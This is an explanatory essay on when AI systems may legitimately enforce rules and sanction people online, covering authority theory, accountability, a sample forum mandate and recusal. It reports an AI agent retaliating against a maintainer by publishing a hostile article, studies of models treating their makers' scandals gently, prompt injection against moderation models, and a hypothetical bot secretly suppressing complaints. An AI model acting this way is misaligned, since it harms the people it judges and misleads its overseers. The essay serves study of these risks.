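# Legitimacy, recusal and graduated sanctions when AI systems enforce rules on people

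## What it means for an AI system to hold authority over people

An AI enforcer is an AI system that applies rules to people and can impose sanctions on them or recommend that someone else do so. Most AI enforcers work online, where they determine which posts stay up and which accounts stay active. An AI enforcer's operator is the company, community or public body that deploys it and is accountable for it.

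In an invented but ordinary case, a nurse in Toronto posts a photograph of a healing wound on a large social network to show colleagues how to change a dressing. Within a second, the network's AI system scores the image as graphic violence and removes it. Because the system removed another of her pictures last year, it also stops her from posting for seven days. She receives a notice that gives the restriction, the rule behind it and a one-line statement of the facts. She has never heard of the rule. She presses the button marked "disagree" and writes two sentences about wound care. Four minutes later, a second AI system replies that the decision stands. No employee has looked at the photograph or her explanation.

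In the European Union, she would have had a legal right to that notice. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires hosting services to send a "statement of reasons" to users whose content they restrict. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the statement includes the type of restriction, the grounds and the facts. Her ignorance of the rule is also common. Blackwell (2025) notes in *Content Moderation Futures* that many users first learn that a rule exists when they break it, often without meaning to.

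The network had the power to do all this. Whether it had the right to, and whether the nurse thinks it did, are separate questions.

### Power, authority and legitimacy

Power is the ability to make people comply. An AI enforcer with the right software permissions has a great deal of power because it can disable a member's text box, which stops her from posting whether or not she agrees.

Authority is a claimed right to give directions that others have a duty to follow. That duty distinguishes authority from power, and the distinction is clearest when a website lacks the power to keep a banned member out. She can often open a new account in two minutes, and if doing so is wrong, it is because she had a duty to stay away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) distinguishes three meanings of political authority, all of which also apply to a website. A ruler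 may be morally justified in issuing and enforcing directions, even if nobody has a duty to obey them. A ruler may be able to create duties just by issuing directions. Or a ruler may have a full right to rule, which combines both of these with a claim to its subjects' obedience. A website's operator could easily have only the first. Because it owns the servers, it may do no wrong in muting someone, even though that person has no duty to obey it.

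Most theorists accept that duties of this kind do not depend on the merits of the particular order. If an AI enforcer with real authority tells a member to stop replying in a thread, she has a reason to stop because of who gave the order, even if the thread was civil. Philosophers dispute whether any AI system could have such authority.

Legitimacy has two senses that are easy to confuse. An authority has justified legitimacy if it has the right to rule by some moral standard, which has to be named because people disagree about whether consent, fair procedure or good results confer that right. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed. The sociologist Max Weber based his account on belief because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he thought faith in a social order produces more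 stable behaviour than self-interest or habit does. An operator therefore has a practical reason to care about perceived legitimacy, whatever it thinks of the philosophy. User surveys also measure belief, so a high score doesn't settle whether the authority is morally justified.

An AI system's right to rule and people's belief in that right can exist separately. Suppose a gaming community likes its moderation bot, which is quick and polite and, as far as anyone can see, treats everybody alike. The operator has secretly instructed it to remove complaints about a sponsor's headset and label them spam. The members believe that the bot has the right to decide, but by almost any moral standard they are wrong. Now suppose the members of a housing cooperative write their forum's rules together, vote to install an AI enforcer and keep the power to overturn any of its decisions. It applies the rules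 accurately. Then a false rumour spreads that the chairwoman feeds it the names of her enemies, and people go on obeying only to keep their accounts. If a fair vote confers the right to rule, the enforcer still has that right, even though the members no longer believe it does.

The distinction between the two is not perfectly sharp. The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that their believing in its legitimacy is not enough. The gamers' bot is already unfair by their own standards, but they don't know about the headset.

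A sanction is a penalty for breaking a rule. The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out the form that platforms fill in to report their decisions to the EU. Its options range from labelling a post or showing it to fewer people, through removing it and stopping the author's payments, to closing the account. Recusal is a decision-maker's withdrawal from a case because of a conflict of interest or the appearance of one. A conflict of interest is a stake or tie that could bias its judgement, whether or not it does. Procedural justice is the fairness of how an authority makes and communicates a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the outcome. The nurse could have lost after a careful hearing or won by luck. An appeal is a request that a decision be examined again, with the power to change it. The nurse had one only if the second system was able to restore her photograph.

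### Four kinds of AI enforcer

The demands an operator can reasonably make of an AI enforcer depend on what the system can take into account, which differs between systems. For example, suppose a member writes, "Yesterday he told me to go and die, and nobody did anything." The rules forbid telling anyone to die, but they allow members to report abuse.

The simplest enforcer is a list of keyword rules. *Constitutional agents for online governance* (Schneider) gives the example of Reddit's Automod, which lets a community's moderators program actions in advance. Such a system is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. A rule against the phrase "go and die" removes a complaint containing the phrase as well as the threat itself, but misses a threat with one letter changed. Anyone who has seen the list can predict what the filter will do, and the filter makes no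 exceptions for friends unless whoever wrote the list included them. Such filters are hardly AI by current standards, but they belong here because operators run them alongside more sophisticated systems, and people whose posts are removed usually can't tell which system removed them.

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, then gives each new post a score. The operator chooses the score that triggers an action. *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* (Feerst, around 2022) describes a rule against nudity that uses a second score to make an exception for breastfeeding. The system blocks an image only if its confidence that a nipple is visible exceeds 95 percent and its confidence that no baby appears exceeds 80 percent. A classifier can also weigh signals from outside the post, such as the account's age, where its owner logs in from and whether it has ties to an earlier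 disinformation campaign.

The complaint about yesterday's threat would probably get a middling score, since it has the words of a threat in an unusual frame. Whether the system flags it then depends on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more threats but also produces more false positives, cases in which the system finds a violation where there was none. The classifier is trained to reproduce people's labels rather than to interpret the rule itself, so a real change in the rule generally requires new labels and new training. Feerst argues that a system can become more accurate at finding dogs because people can agree on whether a picture shows one, but they do not agree on what counts as hate speech. A classifier trained on their disagreement will only deliver a contested answer faster and in greater volume.

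A language model can take the written rules as its instructions. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, call this "policy-as-prompt". They cite gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, which reasons from a developer's written policy to a decision and explains it. The operator can change a rule by editing a sentence. Given the complaint, such a model can apply the exception for reporting abuse, leave the post up and explain why. It cannot find out whether the accusation is true, because it has only the post and the rules.

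Neumann and colleagues doubt that this is enough to govern a community. The model developer's instructions rank above the operator's rules, so what looks like a hard rule is one instruction among several. A hostile member can hide text in a post that the model treats as a command, which is known as prompt injection. Human moderators also know a great deal that never reaches the prompt, such as how a group jokes or what it settled in last month's argument. Over time, a community may even rewrite its rules to fit what the model can apply. Better models will misread fewer posts and follow fewer hidden commands, but they will still lack facts that nobody wrote down or passed on.

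An agent, meaning a language model with tools, can get some of those facts itself. It can look up a member's history, read other threads, send messages and carry out a sanction. Schneider imagines a social platform on which every community gives a governance bot its own constitution, written in plain language, which might include both a voting threshold and a paragraph about the group's values. He came to the idea reluctantly, after years of arguing that the software underlying online self-government should be deterministic. Given the complaint, an agent could work out who had done what, which none of the simpler systems could do. It could open yesterday's thread, find the threat, see that the two members have been quarrelling for weeks, ask both what happened and mute the man who made the threat.

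The system still has only the information it can access, so it would miss a quarrel that took place by telephone. It also has few ways to check what members tell it. Unlike a keyword filter, which is cruder but consistent, it can produce different outputs from the same prompt, so two people who did the same thing may be treated differently.

### Recommending and deciding

A simple system can have more authority over people than a sophisticated one. For example, a keyword filter may be able to ban people outright, while an agent may only draft notes to a moderator. Feerst divides moderation into noticing something, judging it against a rule and acting on the judgement, and an operator can automate any of these steps without the others. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Congress that an AI did more than 95 percent of Facebook's hate speech removals, and that an AI "identified" 98 or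 99 percent of the terrorist content that the company took down. Feerst reads the hate speech figure as a claim that software judged and removed the posts, and the terrorism figure as a claim that software found the posts, after which people probably judged and removed them. The European Commission's form distinguishes these cases, with one field for automated detection and another for whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

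An AI system recommends a sanction when a person must still choose before anything happens to the member, and decides when the sanction takes effect without that choice. In practice, many cases fall between the two. Blackwell describes contract moderators who review hundreds of items a day and have seconds for each. Someone who confirms a machine's suggestions at that speed is formally the decision-maker, but if she lacks the time or information to disagree, the machine has in effect decided.

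### Where AI enforcers act, and how much they decide

According to Neumann and colleagues, classifiers are now the first line of moderation on almost all major social platforms, and the remaining human moderators mostly handle edge cases and appeals or label training data. On chat servers, volunteers install bots with administrator powers. Game companies screen players' chat and mute offenders. Delivery and ride-hailing companies use automated checks to suspend workers' accounts, so a worker who is wrongly flagged loses income.

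Official numbers exist mainly for platforms in the EU, which must send their statements of reasons to a public register, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026, the database showed that 367 platforms had reported about 3.8 billion decisions over the previous 180 days, 43 percent of them fully automated.

That figure is only partly about speech. Two of the three most reported kinds of violation concern prohibited products and consumer information, so many of the decisions were probably about shop listings. The platforms also decide for themselves whether to label a decision as automated. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million statements that the eight largest social platforms filed for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91 percent of its decisions as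 fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual but reported making practically all of them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Facebook and Instagram labelled none as fully automated, although both described extensive automation in their separate periodic reports. Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn also reported far more automation in those reports than in the database. Since most of these discrepancies involve too little automation being labelled, the labels probably understate how much software decides, at least on social media. The European Commission was still discussing such inconsistencies with the platforms at its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* on 2 December 2026.

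Nearly all of this enforcement applies private rules. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99 percent of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rule that the nurse broke was also private.

### A forum of 40,000 members

The same questions are easier to follow in a smaller setting, such as an invented forum with 40,000 members, of whom 2,000 are very active and the rest mostly read. Its operator has installed an AI agent to enforce the rules. The agent has the forum's written rules and can search old posts, message members and remove posts. It can also mute members, who can then read but not write until the mute ends, or ban them, which closes their accounts. The software lets it do any of this to any member at any time. The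 operator has not yet decided which rules the agent may enforce, or how severe a penalty it may impose without a person's approval.

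## Deciding what an AI system may enforce

The forum's operator can test how accurately the agent applies each rule, but accuracy alone doesn't give the agent the right to enforce that rule. A stranger who judged every post correctly would still have no right to ban anyone. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people ask what gives a system the right to govern them as well as how well it works. He notes that social media companies gave far more people a way to publish but still faced a crisis over who had put them in charge of public speech.

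The operator needs a reason why the agent's decisions should bind anyone. Philosophers have offered several, and they don't all permit the same things.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer is that authority is justified when it serves the people under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, both set out the steps:

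1. People have reasons that apply to them whatever anyone orders. A forum member has reason not to bury other people's posts under advertisements, even if no rule forbids it.
2. An authority should base its directives mainly on those reasons.
3. A directive binds a person if she would act better on her reasons by treating it as binding than by working things out for herself. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
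4. The matter must be one on which acting well is more important than deciding for oneself.
5. When all this holds, the directive replaces the reasons behind it. She doesn't put it on the scales next to them and weigh everything again.

Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who has never thought about inflatable toys still wants a well-run club, and the board can presumably judge better than she can what that requires. She therefore has reason to follow the rule without examining its merits.

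Authority of this kind covers only the people who would do better by following it, and only on the matters where they would. Suppose a forum member wants to post a link to her charity run in several threads, and each post looks harmless to her. The agent can see that eleven other people have done the same thing that morning, and it tells her to stop for the day. On Raz's view the agent's order can bind her, because she already had reason not to swamp the forum but had no way of knowing that her posts would help do so.

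Suppose the agent tells her to stop insulting a man who has been her friend for ten years and who clearly enjoys insulting her back. She knows him and the agent has only the text, so she would probably do better to trust her own judgement, and the order fails at the third step. An order about how she may write about her late husband fails at the fourth step, even if the agent has excellent taste, because that is her decision.

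Raz's test also supplies the best case for automation. If people act better by following an enforcer that is fast and never tired, that counts towards its authority. Platforms reported 3.8 billion decisions to the EU over 180 days, or about 21 million a day. At 500 items per person per day, reviewing that many would take some 42,000 people, not counting the work of reading posts that were left up. Blackwell describes such work as poorly paid, with constant exposure to objectionable material and complex, changing policies that moderators must memorise. An operator who can spare people that work has a moral reason to do so. Speed matters on a small forum too. If someone posts a member's home address at three in the morning, the damage is done before any volunteer wakes up.

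Consistency is a weaker argument for AI enforcement than it looks, because a single system applies any blind spot to everyone. Treating like cases alike is part of fairness, and one system may do it better than a dozen tired moderators. But Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, draw on research into government offices to argue that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another and sometimes question their instructions. An office that hands its judgement to one system may lose these checks.

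In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall (2011) argues that Raz's normal justification thesis gives "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. He gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would make more money by doing whatever he says. She may be foolish to ignore him, but she isn't accountable to him for it, and he has no standing to demand that she obey. Similarly, an excellent moderation agent could be worth listening to without having any standing to demand obedience.

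Raz replied that someone can have a duty to follow a directive without owing that duty to whoever issued it. His defenders can add that how a client invests is her own affair, so the adviser fails at the fourth step. This second reply seems right about the adviser, and it leaves the agent with a stronger claim to authority than his, since flooding a forum is not a member's own affair. But it doesn't fully answer Darwall. A member who ignores a sound order to stop posting links may have acted badly, but she can still fairly ask what entitles this particular system to punish her. Nathan Adams proposed a helpful amendment, that an authority must also be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with changing what other people ought to do. An agent might meet the first condition, but nobody has a good way of telling whether it meets the second, so the operator should meet that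 one.

Raz also requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate, and Placani doubts that they often can. They may be unable to compare the value of acting well with the value of deciding for themselves, and "acting well" may be too vague to settle whether the authority has improved anything. For spam, the operator can partly address this doubt by publishing how often the agent is wrong, because people mostly agree on what spam is. For insults or hate speech, a published accuracy figure mainly shows how often the agent agreed with whoever labelled the test cases. This is a reason to limit the agent's authority to rules whose application members can check.

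### Power that people can contest

The agent may pass Raz's test for spam, but the software still lets it ban any member at any time. Philip Pettit would object to this power even if the agent never banned anyone unfairly.

Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political thought, which is unrelated to the American party. Republicans in this sense hold that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will, a condition they call domination. A servant with a kind master is still unfree, because her comfort depends on his staying kind.

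Interference does not always dominate, however. A man who gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet, and tells her to make him wait a day whenever he asks for it, has arranged the interference himself and controls it. Pettit applies the same reasoning to the state. People need protection from one another, which requires someone with the power to coerce, and that power would dominate them unless they controlled it. He concludes in *On the People's Terms* that state coercion need not subject anyone to domination so long as people share equally in control over those in power. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, he finds theories that base a state's legitimacy on its benefits or merits less satisfactory than theories that base it on whose will the state follows. Of the latter, he argues, only the theory based on control keeps people from being dominated.

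On this view, benefits alone do not make a system legitimate, so even a perfect spam filter is legitimate only if members can control it. For someone who has just lost her posting rights, control means above all being able to appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. Over a longer period, it also means being able to take part in changing the rule.

It also matters who holds this power. It belongs to whoever can instruct the agent, which has no aims of its own against anyone. Both the operator and the model's developer can instruct it, and the developer's instructions outrank the operator's.

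Some republicans might still welcome the agent. *Digital Domination* (2025) warns that AI could impose a new kind of domination, but it reports that Sparks and Jayaram argued in 2022 that government by algorithm may protect republican liberty better than government by people. They accept that it could also make matters worse. Their argument is appealing on a forum, where a human moderator can hold a grudge for years. But it works best for a fixed rule that nobody can quietly alter. An operator who can rewrite a language model's instructions overnight has as much arbitrary power as before and one less check on it, because human moderators can refuse to carry out an order that disgusts them.

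Pettit's demand has more force on a website the more people would lose by leaving. Nobody has to use a website, so members who dislike the agent but stay arguably consent to it. David Hume rejected the same argument about states, on the grounds that someone carried aboard a ship asleep, who can escape only by jumping into a stormy sea, does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on deck. His answer applies less to a forum about model railways, where leaving means an evening's irritation, than to the only busy support group for a rare disease, or to a delivery app that a courier relies on for her income.

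An equal share of control over the agent does not give any member a veto. Many of the people who contest its decisions will be spammers and bullies, and a determined one can contest everything. If the agent's authority depended on their agreement, the worst members could block enforcement that protects the rest. A spammer instead gets one appeal and one vote on the rules, like everybody else, and the agent can still enforce the rules against him when he loses.

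Abiri grants that procedures like those of the Oversight Board, the court-like body that reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, can make a company's decisions less arbitrary. But such procedures cannot justify the company's holding that power in the first place. A forum of 40,000 members can better justify an AI agent's power to enforce its rules, because members could realistically vote to change those rules or remove the agent. Research on shared fisheries and forests gives a practical reason for this kind of control, since monitors there tend to work best when they are accountable to the people they monitor.

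### Someone who can be blamed

Even if members control a forum's rules, there may be nobody to hold responsible for a wrongful ban. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a 2026 opinion piece by the doctor and bioethicist Adam Schiavi, describes how this can happen. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent researched him and published an article that portrayed the rejection as prejudice. The person responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh and said that it had acted on its own with little oversight, but did so anonymously, which left Shambaugh with nobody to take his complaint to.

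Schmitz and Bryson give the fullest argument that this makes an exercise of power illegitimate. They write about public offices, but little of their argument depends on that. An institution has legitimate power only if someone is ultimately responsible for what it does, and to hold someone responsible, penalties must be able to influence them. People fear losing their liberty, rank and income, cannot simply switch those fears off, and can understand and negotiate the duties that others place on them. An AI system may respond to incentives, but its developer can remove that response as easily as it put it in, and can delete the memory of any punishment. So people have to be ultimately responsible. If an institution pretends that the machine is, it creates what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink, where responsibility is lost while everybody believes that someone has it.

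Schmitz and Bryson require that the person named as responsible have discretion as well as something to lose. A contract moderator who confirms a machine's suggestions every few seconds has plenty to lose but almost no discretion. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that artificial agents could be accountable without being responsible. People could monitor, modify, disconnect or delete an agent that misbehaved. Those are sensible precautions, but Schmitz and Bryson see no more reason to call them accountability than to say that a swatted fly has been held to account. Deleting the system that removed the Toronto nurse's photograph also wouldn't restore the photograph or give her an apology.

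Scale poses a more serious problem for the argument. If the forum's agent makes 200 decisions a day, no one person will see most of them, and blaming the person responsible for the agent for a bad one seems like an empty formality. The reply must be that she is answerable because she let the agent make decisions of that kind, chose the checks on it, and can correct its mistakes. She is still less fully answerable for each decision than a judge is for a judgment. That seems adequate for a mistaken one-day mute but much less so for a permanent ban, because the member loses more and there is usually time for a person to review the case.

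Even the thinner kind requires someone who can tell when the agent is wrong. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Lecture I* (2024), calls the most powerful AI systems fundamentally inscrutable and finds it hard to see how they could meet even basic criteria of legitimacy, such as publicity. Schmitz and Bryson answer that people can check a system's work without understanding how it works internally. If the agent removes a post for advertising, a moderator can read the post and the rule and see whether the post broke the rule.

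That is convincing when the evidence fits on a page, but less so when a system closes an account based on 300 weak signals, none of which would mean much to a person. Lazar also argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that showing a decision was permissible does not show that the right procedure produced it or that the right person had authority to make it. The matching exercise leaves out procedure and authority, which the answerable person also needs to be able to explain.

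### What people accept

Experiments can test whether people believe that an AI enforcer has the right to decide. In an early one, *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Christina Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users moderation decisions attributed at random to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants rated the expert panels as more legitimate than the juries or the algorithm, although earlier research had suggested that juries would do best because they are independent and drawn from the users themselves. Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it.

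*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (2025), by Cameron Martel and colleagues, reports a larger experiment with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans. Participants again rated experts as more legitimate than ordinary users or a computer algorithm. But they saw juries of ordinary users as more legitimate when the juries were larger, were politically balanced, required jurors to know something about the news, or discussed cases before deciding. They rated the best-designed juries about as legitimate as the experts. The experiment did not vary the verdicts, so participants were responding to how the verdicts were reached.

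Neither experiment tested a language model. Unlike an algorithm that only returns a verdict, a language model can quote the rule and answer questions about it, which might narrow the gap with experts or might just annoy people. The participants also judged decisions about other people's posts, so surveys of users whom a platform has penalised are closer to what the forum's operator needs to know.

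Still, the effect of agreement should worry her, because it suggests that an agent could earn high ratings by ruling the way most members like, including against unpopular members. The gaming community's bot, with its secret instructions about the headset, would get high ratings in such a survey.

### What administrators would not hand over

People sometimes prefer that an AI system, rather than a person, enforce rules. For *Creating Group Rules with AI*, Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in India who run WhatsApp groups, from family chats with fewer than 20 members to university and neighbourhood groups with more than 100. Each administrator first drafted rules with Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp. The researchers then showed the administrator mock-ups of an assistant that reported problem messages, suggested new rules and offered to warn offenders, either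 privately or in front of the group.

The administrators were willing to delegate information gathering to the assistant, such as summarising violations or spotting that a group kept drifting into politics, but wanted to keep the work that depended on relationships. Most who ran small groups would not let the assistant contact a friend who had broken a rule, and one said this would be "AI censorship". They also doubted that it would understand sarcasm, film references or the mix of languages their members write in. Even in formal groups, some thought that a warning from a machine would sound weak and that an offender would take a message from the administrator more seriously.

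The exceptions mostly involved danger or embarrassment, where the AI could play what the researchers called the "bad cop". A woman who ran a large group of computer science students, most of them men, said she would use the AI to warn members who posted adult jokes, because the ones she didn't know might harass her if she warned them herself. Others liked the idea of having the AI correct an elderly relative.

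An AI system that plays the bad cop protects the administrator partly by hiding her decision to use it. This protection is useful, but it is in tension with the demand for an answerable person. A forum can reduce the conflict by naming someone other than the volunteer who handles the case as the answerable person, preferably someone harder to intimidate.

The study is small, and the participants were young and college-educated. They were reacting to mock-ups, so the study doesn't show how they would behave after six months with a working assistant. It is still directly relevant to the forum because many administrators thought they had no right to decide alone to let an AI read their members' messages, and wanted members to give explicit consent that they could withdraw.

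Neumann and colleagues worry that a community that writes its rules into a prompt will lose the discussions that help moderators revise them, and that administrators would notice this only gradually. When moderators disagree about a borderline post, they have to work out what the rule is for. They explain their thinking to one another and sometimes to the members, who may object, and the rule changes as a result. With a prompt, the text alone has to provide everything these discussions did. The moderators also stop applying the rules, so they lose the feel for members' behavior that they need to revise the rules well. Some may also keep the prompt secret so that members can't game it, which prevents members from seeing the rule the agent is applying.

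For these reasons, and because a language model cannot take responsibility, Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist people's decisions or supplement their deliberations. Their position paper contains no measurements, and the conclusion seems too strong for spam, which moderators seldom deliberate about. It is more persuasive for insults and off-topic arguments, where a rule means little until people have argued over some cases.

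An AI system can also propose rules for people to deliberate about. In the WhatsApp study, the assistant proposed that members of a support group for people with albinism, which often affects eyesight, keep their audio messages short and clear. The group relied on audio messages but had never thought to make a rule about them, and the man who runs it was pleased with the suggestion.

### Writing the mandate

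A mandate sets out the terms on which an AI enforcer may act, and it should be specific. Schiavi writes that an agent's owner should state which kinds of message it may send, to whom and for what purposes, and when it must stop and ask, rather than just saying that it "can use email". By that standard, "the agent moderates the forum" is too vague to count as a mandate.

Whoever grants an AI system the power to enforce rules must have the authority to do so. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), also by Lazar, argues that people should exercise power in an institution only if they have the authority to do so there, since otherwise its members are not governing themselves. Suppose the forum's operator announces that the agent will start on Monday unless anyone objects, and nobody does. Lea Brilmayer, a legal scholar, imagined a window washer who swings in during a board meeting and puts a proposal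 to the directors. Their silence would not bind them to it, because he had no standing to propose anything. The operator has more standing than the window washer, but most of her 40,000 members will never read the announcement, so she would do better to hold a vote.

Call her Joan Pereira. She owns the forum and runs it with six volunteer moderators. After two weeks of discussion, the members approve these terms:

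| Term | The forum's mandate |
|---|---|
| Rules covered | Advertising and repeated links; posting anyone's private details; sales listings outside the sales board. On insults and off-topic posts, the agent may only alert a moderator. |
| Sanctions it may impose alone | Hiding a post; muting a member for up to 24 hours. A moderator decides on any longer mute and on every ban. |
| Answerable person | Joan Pereira, named on the rules page and in every notice. |
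| Who may change the terms | Members, by vote. Pereira may reword the agent's instructions to fit the rules and must announce each change. |
| Expiry | Six months after the vote, unless members renew it. |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Any sanction outside these terms; more than 10 wrong decisions in a monthly sample of 200; seven days without an answerable person; a vote of the members. |

The rules the agent may enforce are ones a moderator can check from the post and where it appeared. The agent also has an advantage in enforcing them because it can read every thread at any hour. Moderators still handle insults, and they should discuss a few of the difficult ones each month, even when they could settle them quickly alone.

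Pereira should also remove the ban permission from the agent's account, so that the agent cannot ban anyone whatever the model does. An instruction in the prompt would not reliably prevent bans. The software should likewise limit the agent's mutes to 24 hours.

She is the right person to name because she can switch the agent off and stands to lose her reputation and her members if it treats people badly. If one of the volunteers were named instead, they would take the blame for an agent they did not control. Being answerable also means she must repair harm. If the agent wrongly hides a post for advertising, she restores it, and if other members saw the accusation, she tells them it was false. She may need help with this work, but she remains responsible for the agent's mistakes.

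The rule about changes also has to cover changes to the underlying model, which nobody on the forum makes. If the developer replaces the model, the agent may start interpreting the same instructions differently overnight. Pereira should treat a new model as a change to the terms, test it on old cases and tell the members before it sanctions anyone. Frequent changes also cause problems. An essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that communities need stable rules, so that people can predict what others will punish, but also need to adapt. Communities can do both if a recognised body changes the rules by a known procedure. On the forum, that body is the membership. Pereira can keep the agent's exact method of detecting spammers secret, but the rules have to be public.

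The agent's mandate lapses after six months, so somebody has to make the case for renewing it, and members have half a year of results to look at. If the mandate continued until someone objected, members' apathy would keep the agent in power indefinitely.

Withdrawal is too slow for an emergency, so any moderator may also pause the agent at once and explain afterwards. Schiavi wants the owner to have an absolute right to do this without penalty. Because the forum's owner won't always be awake, it makes sense to extend that right to the volunteers. During a pause, a home address posted overnight could stay up until a volunteer noticed it. Whoever pauses the agent should therefore watch new posts for private details, or find another moderator who can, until it is running again. Any mutes the agent has already imposed expire within a day.

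The threshold of 10 errors is a compromise. An agent that is wrong 3 percent of the time would exceed it by chance in about one month out of 25, while one that is wrong 8 percent of the time would exceed it in more than nine months out of ten. Pereira could ask for a second sample before withdrawing the mandate for too many errors. She doesn't need one if the agent imposes a sanction outside its terms. If it bans someone, it still has a permission that she thought she had removed, and she should shut it down until she finds that permission.

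Ending the agent's mandate does not correct its earlier mistakes, so a moderator should then review the posts that are still hidden, starting with those from the month that caused the trouble, and restore any that the agent had no good reason to hide.

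## Recognising a conflict of interest and stepping aside

Two weeks after the vote, a member of Pereira's forum posts the same link in three threads. It leads to a spreadsheet that he says shows Pereira takes money from a company whose products the forum reviews. The agent's mandate lets it hide repeated links, which these clearly are. But the post accuses Pereira, who writes the agent's instructions and can switch it off. If the agent hides the links, members will wonder whether repetition was the real reason.

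An agent with a mandate to enforce rules may still need to step aside from a particular case. Legal systems have long held that no one may judge their own case, and the rule applies even to honest judges.

### Actual bias and the appearance of bias

In 1852 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set aside a decree that the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, had made in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares. The judges did this even though they said nobody could suppose that the shares had influenced him.

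A decision-maker is actually biased if something other than the merits changes the decision. There is apparent bias if an outsider could reasonably think the decision-maker is biased. Since *Porter v Magill* in 2001, English courts have asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer, having considered the facts, would see a real possibility of bias. The observer has to be informed, so a baseless rumour is not enough. The housing cooperative's enforcer would pass this test, because an informed observer would know that the chairwoman wasn't giving the enforcer names.

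Wikipedia applies a similar idea to its administrators, volunteers who can delete pages and block accounts. Under the wording in *Administrators/Archive 11* (2011), they should generally not act in cases they have been involved in, because they "may have, or may be seen to have, a conflict of interest". Involvement includes past conflicts with an editor and disputes about the topic, whatever their age or outcome. An administrator who argued about an article years ago should therefore leave a new dispute about it to another administrator.

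Wikipedia's rule is cruder than the English one but easier to apply, because records usually show whether an administrator took part in a dispute, while people can argue at length about what a fair-minded observer would think. This makes Wikipedia's rule attractive for an AI enforcer, since ordinary software can check the records.

Courts rely on appearances partly because nobody can observe a judge's motives directly. Operators of AI systems can rerun decisions with details changed, which courts can't do with trials. Pereira could take 200 old posts that criticise the developer of the agent's model, replace the developer's name with a competitor's, and see how many decisions change. The appearance standard is still needed even where actual bias can be measured this way, because the test measures a tendency across many posts and doesn't show why the agent hid a particular member's post. That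 member also has to trust whoever ran the test.

### What an AI system can have an interest in

Lord Cottenham could have profited from his shares, but the forum's agent owns nothing and has no career to protect, so it might seem an ideal judge.

The interests of an AI system's operator and developer can influence its decisions, since both have money and reputations at stake. A model's output can also depend on what it has been told about its own identity, even when nothing is at stake. In an experiment in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models true or false information about which model they were, and the models preferred the company associated with the identity they had been given. Models told that they were "Kingo", an invented model, strongly preferred its maker, Ramp AI, which was also invented. They could hardly have learned that preference in training.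 However, the experiment measured preferences between names, and a system that prefers a name may still apply a rule about spam correctly.

An AI enforcer has a conflict of interest when a case involves its operator, its developer, its own output or its own past, and an informed observer would see a real possibility that the connection could change the result. Applying this test doesn't require deciding whether the system wants anything.

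### Cases about the people who make and run the system

The best evidence on developers comes from *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026). Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses before the main experiment. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 of those companies' models discuss them, using 25 different prompts. Other models then scored how favourable each response was. The analysis adjusted for how positive each model was in general and how damaging each story was, to avoid mistaking the effect of milder scandals for loyalty.

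Finke and Casper found that models from four companies treated their own maker's scandals more gently than other companies' scandals. On a scale where 1 would mean total favour towards the maker and total hostility to everyone else, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no such effect. At each of the four companies, the newest model was the least partial, which could be progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

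Another experiment gave contrary results. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post tagged with a company's name and then estimated the probability that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence. GPT-5.5's estimate did not change when the tag named its developer, OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9 percent lower when the tag named its developer, Google. Favouritism seems to depend on the model and the task. A model has less room to be charitable in a forecast than in a discussion of a scandal. Judging whether an accusation is misleading is closer to discussing a scandal, while deciding whether someone posted a link three times leaves little room for charity.

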